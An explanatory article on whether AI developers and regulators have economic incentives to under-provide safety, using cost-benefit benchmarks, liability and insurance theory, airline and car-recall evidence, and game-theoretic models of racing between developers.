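# Incentives of AI Developers and Regulators to Under-Provide Safety

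## What does it mean to provide too little safety?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) decide how much money, time and computing power to spend on keeping their systems from doing harm. Governments make a similar decision when they pass AI laws and fund their enforcement. Economists and political scientists ask whether these decision-makers have reasons to choose less safety than would be best for everyone AI affects. The harms range from a chatbot giving a traveller bad legal advice to a system helping a novice make a biological weapon, and some researchers include human extinction.

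Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies can spend too little on safety without being reckless. Even a manager who cares about safety as much as anyone else can do so if the company pays for every precaution while outsiders get most of the benefit. No amount of spending removes all risk, and at some point one more precaution costs more than it is worth, so a company that leaves some risk is not necessarily spending too little. Deciding how much is enough requires a standard, and the economics of accidents has a simple one.

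### Safety effort

Safety effort is whatever a decision-maker gives up to lower the chance or the size of harm from AI. A developer can give up staff time, computing power, an earlier release or sales. In 2025, for example, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report this in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed. These safeguards take engineers' time to build and computing power to run, and they usually block some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones.

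An agency's effort is largely the time of skilled people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supplied nine members of the secretariat for that same review, who could otherwise have done other work. A legislature spends effort by passing a law and accepting its costs. California's Senate Bill 53 sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks (documents describing how they plan to manage severe risks) and for incident reporting. Most of the cost of complying falls on the companies and very little on the legislators who voted for the bill.

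### A benchmark

Let s be the amount of safety effort, c(s) its cost, p(s) the probability of an accident given that effort, and H the whole harm that an accident would do to everybody, in money. More effort lowers the probability, but each further unit lowers it by less than the one before. The best level for society minimises the sum

c(s) + p(s)H.

At the minimum, c′(s) = −p′(s)H, where the prime marks a rate of change. In other words, another precaution is worth adding only as long as it averts more harm, on average, than it costs.

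Now suppose that the decision-maker bears only part of the harm, h < H. By the same reasoning, they stop adding safety effort where c′(s) = −p′(s)h. This is earlier than before, because each precaution is worth less to them than to society. Safety is then under-provided, meaning that another unit of effort would save society more than it costs, but nobody supplies it. At the point where the decision-maker stops, the next unit of effort would prevent expected harm worth H/h times its cost.

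In a hypothetical example, an accident would cause $1 billion of harm and has a 10% chance of happening with no safety spending. Each $10 million spent on safety divides that probability by about 2.7, so p(s) = 0.1e^(−s/10), where s is safety spending in millions of dollars.

| What the decision-maker bears | Spending ($m) | Chance of accident | Total cost to society ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the harm, all of the cost | 23.0 | 1% | 33.0 |
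| A fifth of the harm, all of the cost | 6.9 | 5% | 56.9 |
| A tenth of the harm or less, all of the cost | 0 | 10% | 100.0 |
| A tenth of the harm, a twentieth of the cost | 30.0 | 0.5% | 35.0 |

Even the ideal decision-maker leaves a 1% chance of disaster, so an accident does not by itself prove that anyone spent too little. The third row shows that a decision-maker with a real stake in avoiding the accident may still do nothing. In the last row, the decision-maker bears little of the harm but even less of the cost, and so buys too much safety. In general, decision-makers do too little when their share of the harm is smaller than their share of the cost, and too much when it is larger. The algebra alone does not make either outcome more likely, so any tendency towards one has to come from facts about who bears the harm and the cost.

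For AI developers, h is likely to fall short of H because victims may not be able to trace a harm to its source and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. The second limit matters most for the rare and very large harms that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies a version of the benchmark to companies that use AI agents inside their own systems. If a breach costs the company L and does further damage of e times L to customers, partners and infrastructure, the total loss is (1 + e)L, but the company counts only L. This affects the amount of AI in use as well as the amount of protection around it, and the company may deploy more AI than is best for society. The simple benchmark holds the activity fixed and covers only how carefully somebody carries it out, but a developer also chooses what to build and how soon to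 release it.

### Safety for customers, for strangers and for everyone

Businesses will pay for some safety because they do not want their chatbots to insult customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. Accidents damage the agencies' reputations or lead to penalties, and extra safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. An agency whose chatbot errs less often has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. The supplier, however, may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not fully compensate it for the value its safety work creates.

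This result usefully counters the idea that markets never reward safety, but it applies narrowly. Agencies can spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits and still spend too little for the public. The model counts only the accident costs that fall on the agencies, so it omits harms that never lead to a lost customer or a fine for an agency. Tsoy also restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks.

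The benchmark matters most for harms to strangers. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The person in the image is not a customer, so they cannot pressure the developer by refusing to buy. The developer bears part of the harm only if a court or regulator holds it responsible or the public turns against it.

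Public anger can raise h substantially. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgments of 272 experts, includes a comment that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. This is one participant's remark and not a finding, but the reasoning is sound within limits. A company that expects one disaster to lead to strict rules for its whole business has an h well above what it would owe in damages.

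Safety efforts also differ in whether they make one product safer or everybody's products safer. If a developer discovers a reliable test for dangerous behaviour and publishes it, the test is a public good, because rivals can use it without using it up and the developer cannot stop them. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may under-provide AI safety because each company pays the whole cost of its own measures but cannot capture all of the benefit, so each has reason to wait for the others to pay. If a test costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of five developers, it is worth $15 million in all, but none of them will fund it alone.

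Not all safety is a public good. Tsoy's supplier improves its model for every agency at once, but an agency that does not pay gets no access, so the improvement is what economists call a club good. A public good can also be supplied despite free-riding. If the test in the example were worth $12 million to one developer, that developer would pay for it and the other four would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states might likewise supply AI safety in their own interest. They also point out that some safety work advances what AI systems can do. A developer then has a commercial reason to fund the work, but sharing the results becomes more awkward, since they may spread capabilities with military or security uses.

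### Voters, officials and organised interests

The textbook answer to externalities and public goods is for government to intervene. Economists in the field of public choice study whether it will do so well. They treat voters, politicians and officials as people who respond to their own incentives, as buyers and sellers do.

If a better AI policy is worth $10,000 to a voter whose ballot has one chance in ten million of deciding the election, working out which candidate has the better policy is worth a tenth of a cent to that voter. Economists call staying uninformed under those conditions rational ignorance. *AI risk and the rational voter*, an undated essay on the forum LessWrong, applies a stronger version from the economist Bryan Caplan, in which people hold whichever belief about policy feels best if a false one does the believer no harm. The essay extends this from voters to shareholders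 and laboratory staff. An employee whose work raises the risk of extinction by 0.001% may treat that as zero when the salary is good.

The essay argues by analogy and contains no data about what voters, shareholders or employees believe. It also doesn't establish whether they would underestimate or overestimate the dangers of AI. A voter with no reason to study AI may ignore a real danger, but may just as easily fear an imaginary one.

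Ignorance matters more when some people have strong reasons to be informed. A few companies with billions at stake in a bill can easily organise to influence it, while millions of people who would each face a slightly higher risk mostly won't. Economists call these concentrated and diffuse interests. Regulatory capture occurs when the organised side shapes public rules, or their enforcement, to serve itself.

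Regulatory capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones, because an established company may welcome an expensive safety requirement that it can afford and a smaller rival cannot. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI regulation is unsafe*, uses public choice reasoning to predict both too much regulation and too little. Rules against misuse, where people turn AI to harmful ends, would include many costly ones that protect small, well-organised groups. Misalignment, where AI systems act on their own against human interests, would get little attention, because governments have weak incentives to care about it. Officials can also lean towards caution, since the public blames them for a disaster that they allowed but seldom for a useful product that they delayed. This puts them in the last row of the table above. A prediction of too little safety therefore has to specify which rule, which risk and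 which group it concerns, because self-interest among politicians and officials can lead to either error.

### Why the right amount is hard to find

If p and H were known, anyone could compute the best level of effort and compare it with what developers and governments spend. Something like this may be possible for everyday chatbot errors, but it is not possible for the largest risks.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the marginal condition to the risk that AI kills everyone. In his model, the best ratio of spending on prevention to ordinary consumption is the product of three numbers: the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. If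 the risk is 1% and falls by 0.01% for each 1% increase in spending, the product is 1.8%. The full model gives a much higher figure. Its baseline is a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if people alive today care nothing for future generations.

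The best amount to spend depends heavily on the assumed risk. It drops to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5%, and to zero if the risk is 0.1%, because even the first dollar would then buy too little safety to be worth spending. Jones ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2% and with similarly wide ranges for the other inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. These percentages reflect the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has measured the underlying quantities.

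Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP was worthwhile in 65.1% of his baseline runs, and he told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and only a very generous count of current safety work would reach that. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise hold that standard cost-benefit analysis implies much more government spending on catastrophic risk, even without giving special weight to future generations. This is decent evidence of a shortfall, but only for a reader who accepts a risk near 1% and believes that money can reduce it. Even a large gap between actual and ideal spending does not show who caused it or why.

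The remaining evidence about incentives is indirect, and the official reviews are cautious about it. In one of them, Bengio and colleagues list market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Companies have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and it is unclear how far existing liability law reaches. But Bengio and colleagues claim only that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the socially best level of effort, and they do not estimate its size. They also report a lack of evidence on how severe and common the emerging risks are, how well precautions work outside the laboratory, and whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. They describe an evidence dilemma for policymakers, in which acting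 early may entrench useless or harmful rules and waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said more bluntly that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking". The case for concern rested on economic theory and on examples from other industries, such as early commercial airlines that sometimes cut corners on safety procedures to keep fares competitive. The same passage acknowledged that, in the long run, damage to their reputations could give AI companies stronger reasons to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests.

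## How much of the harm does a developer pay for?

Whether a developer does enough about safety depends largely on h, the part of an accident's harm that it bears itself. The simplest case is a developer with no rivals, which cannot lose a race by being careful. An accident can still hurt this developer, because victims can sue, customers can leave, insurers can charge more, investors can sell, and staff can quit or refuse to join.

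A company that causes a disaster cannot lose more than it has, however many people it hurts. Higher premiums, higher wages and lower prices can cost a company money before anything goes wrong, while it can still pay, but only if outsiders can tell how dangerous it is.

### Damages

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000. Being liable for a $100,000 accident is no worse for this person than being liable for a $30,000 one, since they lose everything either way. The other $70,000 of harm gives them no reason to be careful.

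An AI developer could be in the same position on a much larger scale. Suppose a developer worth $0.8 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and a safety programme would halve that chance. The programme would prevent $25 billion of expected harm (0.5% of $5 trillion). But the owners can lose only $0.8 trillion, so the programme is worth at most $4 billion to them (0.5% of $0.8 trillion). If it costs $10 billion, they will turn it down, and society misses out on a net gain of $15 billion.

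The $4 billion is a maximum because it assumes that the accident would certainly ruin the company. If a court might find for the company, or a government might rescue it, the owners expect to lose less. The figure also covers every loss that follows the accident, including those from departing customers and a falling share price, because the owners have nothing more to lose once lawsuits have taken everything.

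A developer worth more than $2 trillion would buy the programme, even if it could not pay for the whole disaster, because half a per cent of $2 trillion is $10 billion, the programme's cost. A developer worth $0.8 trillion bears 16% of the harm. By the benchmark, it stops adding precautions when another dollar would still prevent $6.25 of expected harm.

Shavell proves a more general result for strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careful. If the company cannot cover the harm and cares only about its average outcome, it acts as if h in the benchmark equaled its assets. With few enough assets it takes no care, and above that level its care rises with its assets.

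The problem is milder under negligence, the rule by which a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the programme cost $6 billion and courts treated it as the required level of care. Under strict liability, the developer would still refuse it, since it saves the owners only $4 billion. Under negligence, adopting the programme frees the company from liability, which saves the owners 1% of $0.8 trillion, or $8 billion, so they would adopt it. If the programme cost $10 billion, they would refuse it under either rule. The advantage of negligence depends on courts knowing what adequate care is, which is difficult while there is so little evidence about how well AI precautions work outside the laboratory.

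A company can also take reasonable care over an activity it should not undertake at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The developer might similarly consider a release that would add $16 billion to the company's value and give customers another $20 billion of benefit, with the same 1% chance of a $5 trillion accident. The expected harm of $50 billion exceeds the total benefit of $36 billion, so society would be better off without the release. But the owners expect to lose only $8 billion from accidents, which is less than their $16 billion gain, so they go ahead. A negligence rule would not deter them, because a company that takes the required care pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway.

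*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives two reference points for judging whether a developer could pay for a disaster. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company worth $0.8 trillion could in principle pay for the hurricane, but for only a twentieth of the pandemic. In practice it could probably pay less, because much of a technology company's value is expected future profit, which a disaster might destroy before victims could collect any of it. The prospect of that loss would still deter the owners, but the lost value couldn't be used to compensate victims.

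Developers are therefore judgment-proof only for very large accidents. They can afford to pay for everyday harms, so how much they pay depends on how often victims sue and win. If victims succeed a quarter of the time, a developer expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm. Friedman wants other developers to cover what a ruined one cannot pay, but he concedes that this would do little if courts rarely found developers liable. He also states that frontier companies underinvest in safety, though he infers this from their incentives rather than from data on their spending.

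### When the developer is among the victims

Human extinction would kill a developer's owners and managers along with everyone else. This gives them a personal reason to be careful, but not enough of one, because they count only their own loss, which is tiny next to everyone else's.

Suppose the 1% risk is a risk of extinction, and the $10 billion programme would halve it. Each person's chance of dying would fall by half a percentage point. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes this reduction worth $50,000 to each person. It would be worth $50 million in total to a thousand owners and managers, and $17 trillion to the 340 million people of the United States. The owners and managers may be rich and value their own lives much more highly. At $1 billion per life, the programme would be worth $5 billion to them. Adding $4 billion for the value of the company brings the total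 to $9 billion, which is less than the programme's cost, so they would still not pay for it.

Self-preservation is a stronger restraint when the risk is large. Wealthy people gain little from a second fortune, and few would accept a one-in-five chance of death to get it. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe between 10% and 25%, yet Anthropic builds frontier models. This is a poor test of the argument because Anthropic has rivals, and its leaders may think the world would be in more danger without Anthropic.

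Developers may also misjudge the risk. If managers believe that the chance of disaster is 0.01% when it is really 1%, they will do too little to prevent it, even if they would have to pay for all the harm. Making them pay more would not correct the mistake. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company misjudges the risk or understands it and leaves others to bear it. Incentives can also contribute to the misjudgment, since people whose wealth is in a company's shares have little reason to search hard for evidence that its product is dangerous.

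### Insurance

Insurance could make a company pay for harm beyond its assets, because the company pays its premium before any accident. But the company has little reason to buy it. In the $5 trillion example, a fair premium for full cover is 1% of the harm, or $50 billion. Only $8 billion of that would protect the company itself. The other $42 billion would cover harm that the victims would otherwise bear.

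Shavell shows that a company which cares only about its average outcome will never buy such a policy. A company that dislikes risk will buy one only if its assets are above some level, so the companies least able to pay for an accident are the least likely to insure against it.

Now suppose that the company has full insurance anyway, perhaps because the law requires it. If the insurer can check whether the company has adopted the safety programme, the fair premium falls from $50 billion to $25 billion when it does, so the company spends $10 billion to save $25 billion. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way, and the company keeps its $10 billion. In Shavell's analysis, a fully insured company whose insurer cannot observe its care takes no care at all. This is usually worse than having no insurance, because an uninsured company at least has its own assets at risk.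 In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) likewise finds that compulsory insurance tends to strengthen incentives to take care when insurers can observe care and weaken them when insurers cannot. He adds that such requirements may wrongly keep some parties with few assets out of an activity.

Much therefore depends on whether an insurer can observe a developer's precautions. Shavell expects this to be easy when safety means installing a device and hard when it means how people behave, such as how well a utility trains its reactor operators. AI safety involves both kinds of precaution. An insurer could confirm that a developer runs a filter against requests for help with weapons, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the developer's staff took a worrying test result seriously.

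An insurer, like a developer, may be unable to pay for a very large accident, because an insurer with less than $5 trillion cannot credibly promise to pay $5 trillion. In October 2025, Friedman still described commercial insurance against AI catastrophes as something that might become available.

### Customers and what they can see

Customers put useful pressure on developers when they notice the failures themselves. Tsoy examines this in the market described earlier, in which competing businesses such as travel agencies buy a language model from one provider. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. The agencies then add any further training they want and compete for travellers. In the basic version, the provider is not liable for accidents and loses no reputation over them. It gains from a safer model only because agencies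 will pay more for it.

Bargaining limits that gain, because with subscription fees and equal bargaining power, the provider recovers only half of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Suppose that ten agencies would each gain $1 million from a round of training that costs the provider $7 million. The training is worth $10 million in total, but the provider would get back only $5 million, so it wouldn't do the training. The agencies would cover the difference if they acted together, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy finds a similar result when the provider is liable for accidents.

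The agencies have the opposite tendency and spend more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each ignores the sales that its rivals lose. If there are enough agencies and their services are similar enough, they also spend more than would maximise the sum of profits and consumers' gains from trade. This happens when γ²(m − 1) + γ exceeds 2, where m is the number of agencies and γ is the similarity of their services, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Three agencies with a similarity of 0.8 just meet the condition. Neither measure directly includes the harm that accidents do to consumers.

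Even in this market, more competition does not always increase safety, because it also cuts the agencies' profits, and smaller businesses gain less from each improvement. The agencies may also do less to improve safety when the provider does more, although total safety does not fall.

Tsoy's model covers errors that happen often enough for an agency to see them in its costs, and excludes catastrophic risk. When a traveller complains about bad cancellation advice, the agency learns something about the product it bought. Nobody learns about the risk of rare disasters this way. An AI system with a 1-in-100 chance of causing a disaster each year has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one, and a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance has a 99.5% chance, so a buyer who sees five years without a disaster learns almost nothing about which system they have.

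Buyers cannot reward safety they cannot observe. Suppose customers would pay an extra $30 million for a model that had undergone $20 million of additional testing. If they cannot check, the developer could charge the $30 million and skip the tests. Customers who expect this will refuse to pay extra, so a developer that did the tests would lose $20 million. The tests are therefore skipped, even though both sides would have been better off with them. Trusted outside auditors could solve this if they had enough access to verify the work. Even then, customers would mostly pay for their own safety, not that of strangers.

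Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, makes a similar point about airlines, which usually know more about their own safety than passengers do. She notes that an airline might therefore offer either less or more safety than well-informed passengers would buy.

### Investors and staff

Investors are better informed than most customers, but the law limits their losses to the value of their shares. A shareholder with a $10 billion stake loses $10 billion whether the company does $1 trillion of harm or $5 trillion. This shareholder has good reason to want fewer accidents that could ruin the company, but no financial reason to care about any harm beyond that point. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy would also lose money on its other holdings, so it should take more of the harm into account. But it would probably own only a small part of the developer, and it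 would need other shareholders to agree to any change.

Employees, unlike customers, know which tests the company skipped and whether managers heeded the results of the others, so they can respond before an accident. If 3,000 employees each wanted another $100,000 a year to work somewhere they thought reckless, the company would pay $300 million a year. Avoiding that expense would not by itself justify a $10 billion programme. Losing a few dozen irreplaceable researchers might cost far more if it delayed the company's next product by several months.

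The strength of this pressure depends on what employees want. Employees who own shares gain when the company grows, so their financial interests are close to the owners'. But people who join a company because they worry about AI may give up a great deal of money over a safety dispute, and a manager who depends on them has to take that into account.

### Evidence from airlines and car makers

Aviation is a good test of market discipline because crashes are public and investigators usually establish the cause. Insurers pay most of the direct costs of a crash, so the main market penalty for an airline is losing passengers. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand after accidents with the demand they would have expected without them. They found little or no drop in demand before the United States deregulated its airlines in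 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Share prices fell by an average of about 1.3% on the first day of trading after a fatal accident with passengers on board. These losses were statistically significant but very small compared with the total social cost of the accidents.

This suggests that h is low even for a famous and visible kind of harm, but the weak reaction may only mean that passengers largely ignore safety records. Or passengers may already expect an occasional crash, so one more doesn't change their opinion of the airline, but they would leave an airline they caught neglecting safety. In that case, the threat of losing passengers could be effective at keeping airlines careful even if nobody ever sees passengers leave.

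Customers can forget an accident quickly, as they did with the DC-10 airliner. After one crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of passengers who booked on a sample of routes in the next two weeks avoided the aircraft. Within two months, its proportion of bookings was back to within 10% of the earlier level, and the share price of its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had barely moved. Investors had reacted more strongly to a 1979 crash in Chicago that killed 273 people. The company lost about 10% of its market value in four days, and roughly another 10% when the federal regulator grounded the whole fleet. Estimates of the lasting loss vary widely, but the second fall suggests that investors partly fear the government's response to an accident. The same fear is behind the comparison of AI with Three Mile Island.

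The evidence from cars is mixed. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), a student paper, found that 201 American recalls between 1980 and 2016 had no statistically significant effect on share prices. Earlier research, from the 1980s, found that shareholders lost far more from car and drug recalls than the recalls themselves cost. Recalls are also an imperfect guide to how markets punish harm, since a recall may show that a company is dealing with a defect responsibly.

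If the market's penalties were strong and steady, a company's finances should not make much difference to its safety. Rose tested this with data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, controlling for factors such as the length of flights and general improvements over time. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an airline with the average rate of the early 1980s, that would lower the rate from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

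The basic estimate is not very precise, but the relationship between profits and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This makes it less likely that good management explains both. The relationship held mainly for smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect on accidents among the largest. The largest may have had easier access to money, or regulators may have watched them more closely, but Rose could not tell which from her data.

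A Brigham Young University news release describes a later study in which Madsen examined 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. He found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This does not fit the idea that airlines in financial trouble cut safety. A possible explanation is that managers close to a target look for small savings to reach it, without thinking of this as a choice about safety.

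Both studies show that commercial pressure can affect safety in an industry with strict regulation and highly visible accidents, but they differ on which companies to worry about. If the results carried over to AI, Rose's would point to small developers short of money, and Madsen's to any developer just behind its revenue goal or launch date, however rich it is.

### When a developer is too cautious

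The harm discussed so far falls on people other than the developer, and most of the benefit of a new product may too. A company that ignores this benefit will be slow to release worthwhile products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes both the harm and the benefit to others in a model of a single developer deciding when to release an AI system.

The system is either safe or unsafe, and the developer knows only the probability λ that it is unsafe. In each of two periods, a safe system earns the developer a profit of 1 and gives consumers a surplus of C, the value they get beyond what they pay. An unsafe system causes harm D, of which the developer pays L. The developer can release the system immediately, learn whether it is safe, and withdraw it after one period if it is not, or it can spend the first period testing. The tests detect an unsafe system with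 probability β and never flag a safe one as unsafe. The developer weights the second period by δ relative to the first.

Releasing at once is worth (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL to the developer. Testing first, and then releasing if the tests find nothing, is worth δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]. When the tests are good enough to be worth using, the developer releases at once if

λ < 1 / (1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L).

For society the calculation is the same, except that the benefit is 1 + C instead of 1 and the harm is D instead of L. The two agree only if D/L = 1 + C, which is the same as

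(D − L)/L = C/1.

For a developer to make the same decision society would, the harm to outsiders divided by the developer's liability must equal consumer surplus divided by profit. For example, a developer that receives a quarter of the benefit and pays for a quarter of the harm compares the same two amounts as society, each divided by four, so it reaches the same decision.

Suppose consumers gain $3 for every $1 of profit (C = 3), the harm is 40 times the profit, tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, and both periods count equally. The developer's decisions then depend on its liability as follows.

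| Share of the harm that the developer pays | Releases at once if the risk is below | Never releases if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.8% | 55.6% |
| 25% (the same as society's choice) | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 11.1% |

Between the two limits, the developer tests first and releases the system if the tests find nothing. A developer that pays for all the harm is much too cautious. With a risk of 8%, it delays for testing, although society would be better off with an immediate release. With a risk of 15%, it abandons the system, even though testing and then releasing it would be worth more to society than twice the developer's one-period profit. A developer that pays for only a tenth of the harm makes the opposite mistake and releases without testing at a risk of 20%.

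Under this condition, the developer worth $0.8 trillion would release at the right time if customers gained $5.25 for every $1 of profit, because the harm is 6.25 times what the company can pay. If customers gained less, it would release too early. The company could pay in full for an accident the size of Hurricane Katrina, and if a court made it do so, it would be too cautious whenever customers gained anything. This is an objection to the view that developers always have reason to move too fast. The objection does not extend to extinction, because the model assumes that a developer can withdraw a dangerous system after one period and prevent further damage.

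The objection also applies only to whether and when a company releases a product. Benefits that customers don't pay for are a reason to avoid delay, but they don't justify skipping a precaution that causes none. If the $10 billion safety programme can run without changing the release date, it still prevents $25 billion of harm to society and saves the owners at most $4 billion. A developer could therefore keep a useful product off the market for too long and still spend too little on making it safe. The agreement on timing can also fail, since Choi and colleagues show that a rival can push a developer to release too early even when the developer's liability is set correctly.

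## When does competition make developers cut safety?

A developer with rivals may lose customers or its lead while it runs more tests, which can push its safety effort below what it would choose without competitors. This is usually called a race to the bottom, in which each company's safety cuts give the others a reason to make their own. Economists have written several models of such races, most of them in 2026. In some, firms could stop racing voluntarily, and in one, firms sometimes wait too long to release a product.

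### Two firms and two games

Two firms each decide whether to be careful or to cut safety. The table gives their payoffs in arbitrary units, with the row firm's payoff first.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm cuts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each firm does better by cutting safety, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival also cuts. So both firms cut and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

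Cutting safety could also cause a disaster that hurts both firms, whichever of them is to blame. If this risk lowers each firm's expected payoff by 2 whenever at least one of them cuts safety, the firms face a different game.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **Firm cuts** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If its rival is careful, a firm now gets 3 by being careful and only 2 by cutting safety. If its rival cuts safety, the firm still does better by cutting too, since it gets 0 instead of −1. This is a coordination game, because each firm does best by matching the other. Neither firm gains by changing its choice alone if both are careful or if both cut, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

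With these numbers, a firm should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be careful too. More generally, if a disaster costs each firm d on average, the required probability is 1/d. When d is 5, a 20% chance is enough. When d is below 1, even certainty that the rival will be careful is not enough, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as long as the firms know about the danger and would suffer from it themselves. Harm to outsiders affects the firms' decisions only to the extent that the firms have to pay for it.

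The second table also assumes that one careless firm does all the damage and a second adds none. If each firm's cut added its own loss of 2, both firms would get −2 when both cut. A firm would then be careful even against a careless rival, because −1 is better than −2, and there would be no race. The argument that a careful firm might as well cut safety too is therefore strongest for dangers like losing control of a very powerful system, where a single failure could do all the damage. It is weaker for everyday errors, since each firm's errors mostly hurt its own customers.

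*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that it is best to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. On that view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The paper argues that racing is dangerous for the racer too, that winning may be worth less than people expect, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

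Some of the disagreement about what kind of game the AI race is may be about the probability of disaster rather than the logic. A firm that races while its rival holds back wins a prize worth W or, with probability p, causes a disaster that harms it by D. If both hold back, they get nothing. Racing alone is therefore worthwhile only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, or p is below W/(W + D). For a firm that thinks the disaster would be nine times as bad as the prize is good, this limit is 10%. Below the limit the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the firm would rather hold back if its rival did.

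### When being first pays

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, treated safety as a collective action problem. They believed that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to the social optimum than competition allows. Testing and research take time, which puts a company at a disadvantage if being first brings a lasting gain. A first mover can secure scarce researchers and chips, keep its discoveries secret, and win customers who would find it hard to switch.

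They list five conditions that help companies cooperate, and each corresponds to something in the tables above. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being careful. The other four concern the payoffs: a large gain when everyone is careful, a small loss for a careful firm whose rival cuts safety, a small gain for a firm that cuts alone, and a large loss when everyone cuts. The disaster in the second table changed the game by removing the gain from cutting alone.

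Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the first company to develop an AI product may not gain an advantage from being first. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. Some research on other industries suggests that these benefits often outweigh the benefits of being first. Askell and colleagues therefore present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also note that companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, with no fixed endpoint.

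Choi and colleagues include reasons to go first and reasons to go second in the same model. They extend their analysis of a single developer, described earlier, to two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. A firm that releases early keeps a larger share of the market. The two systems may have the same faults, because developers build them in similar ways. Choi and colleagues compare the firms' choices with those that would maximise their joint profit, in cases where an early release loses money on average in the first period.

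If testing is perfect, two competing firms learn nothing from an early release that they would not learn from tests, so they would be better off if both waited. Each may still release early to take the lead. The lead matters most when the rival's system also turns out to be safe, because an unsafe system would leave the market anyway. Two similar systems are more likely to both be safe, so similarity makes the firms more likely to race to release.

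If the systems are identical and tests are poor, each firm can learn about its own system by watching its rival's. For example, a system might have a 30% chance of being unsafe, earning a firm 1 in each period if it is safe and costing the firm 3 if it is not. Ignoring any advantage from going first, an early release has an expected value of −0.2 in the first period. The firm withdraws the system if it proves unsafe, so the second period is worth 0.7, for a total of 0.5. A firm that waits while its rival releases gets the 0.7 without the first-period loss. Each firm would prefer to go second, but if both wait, they learn and earn nothing.

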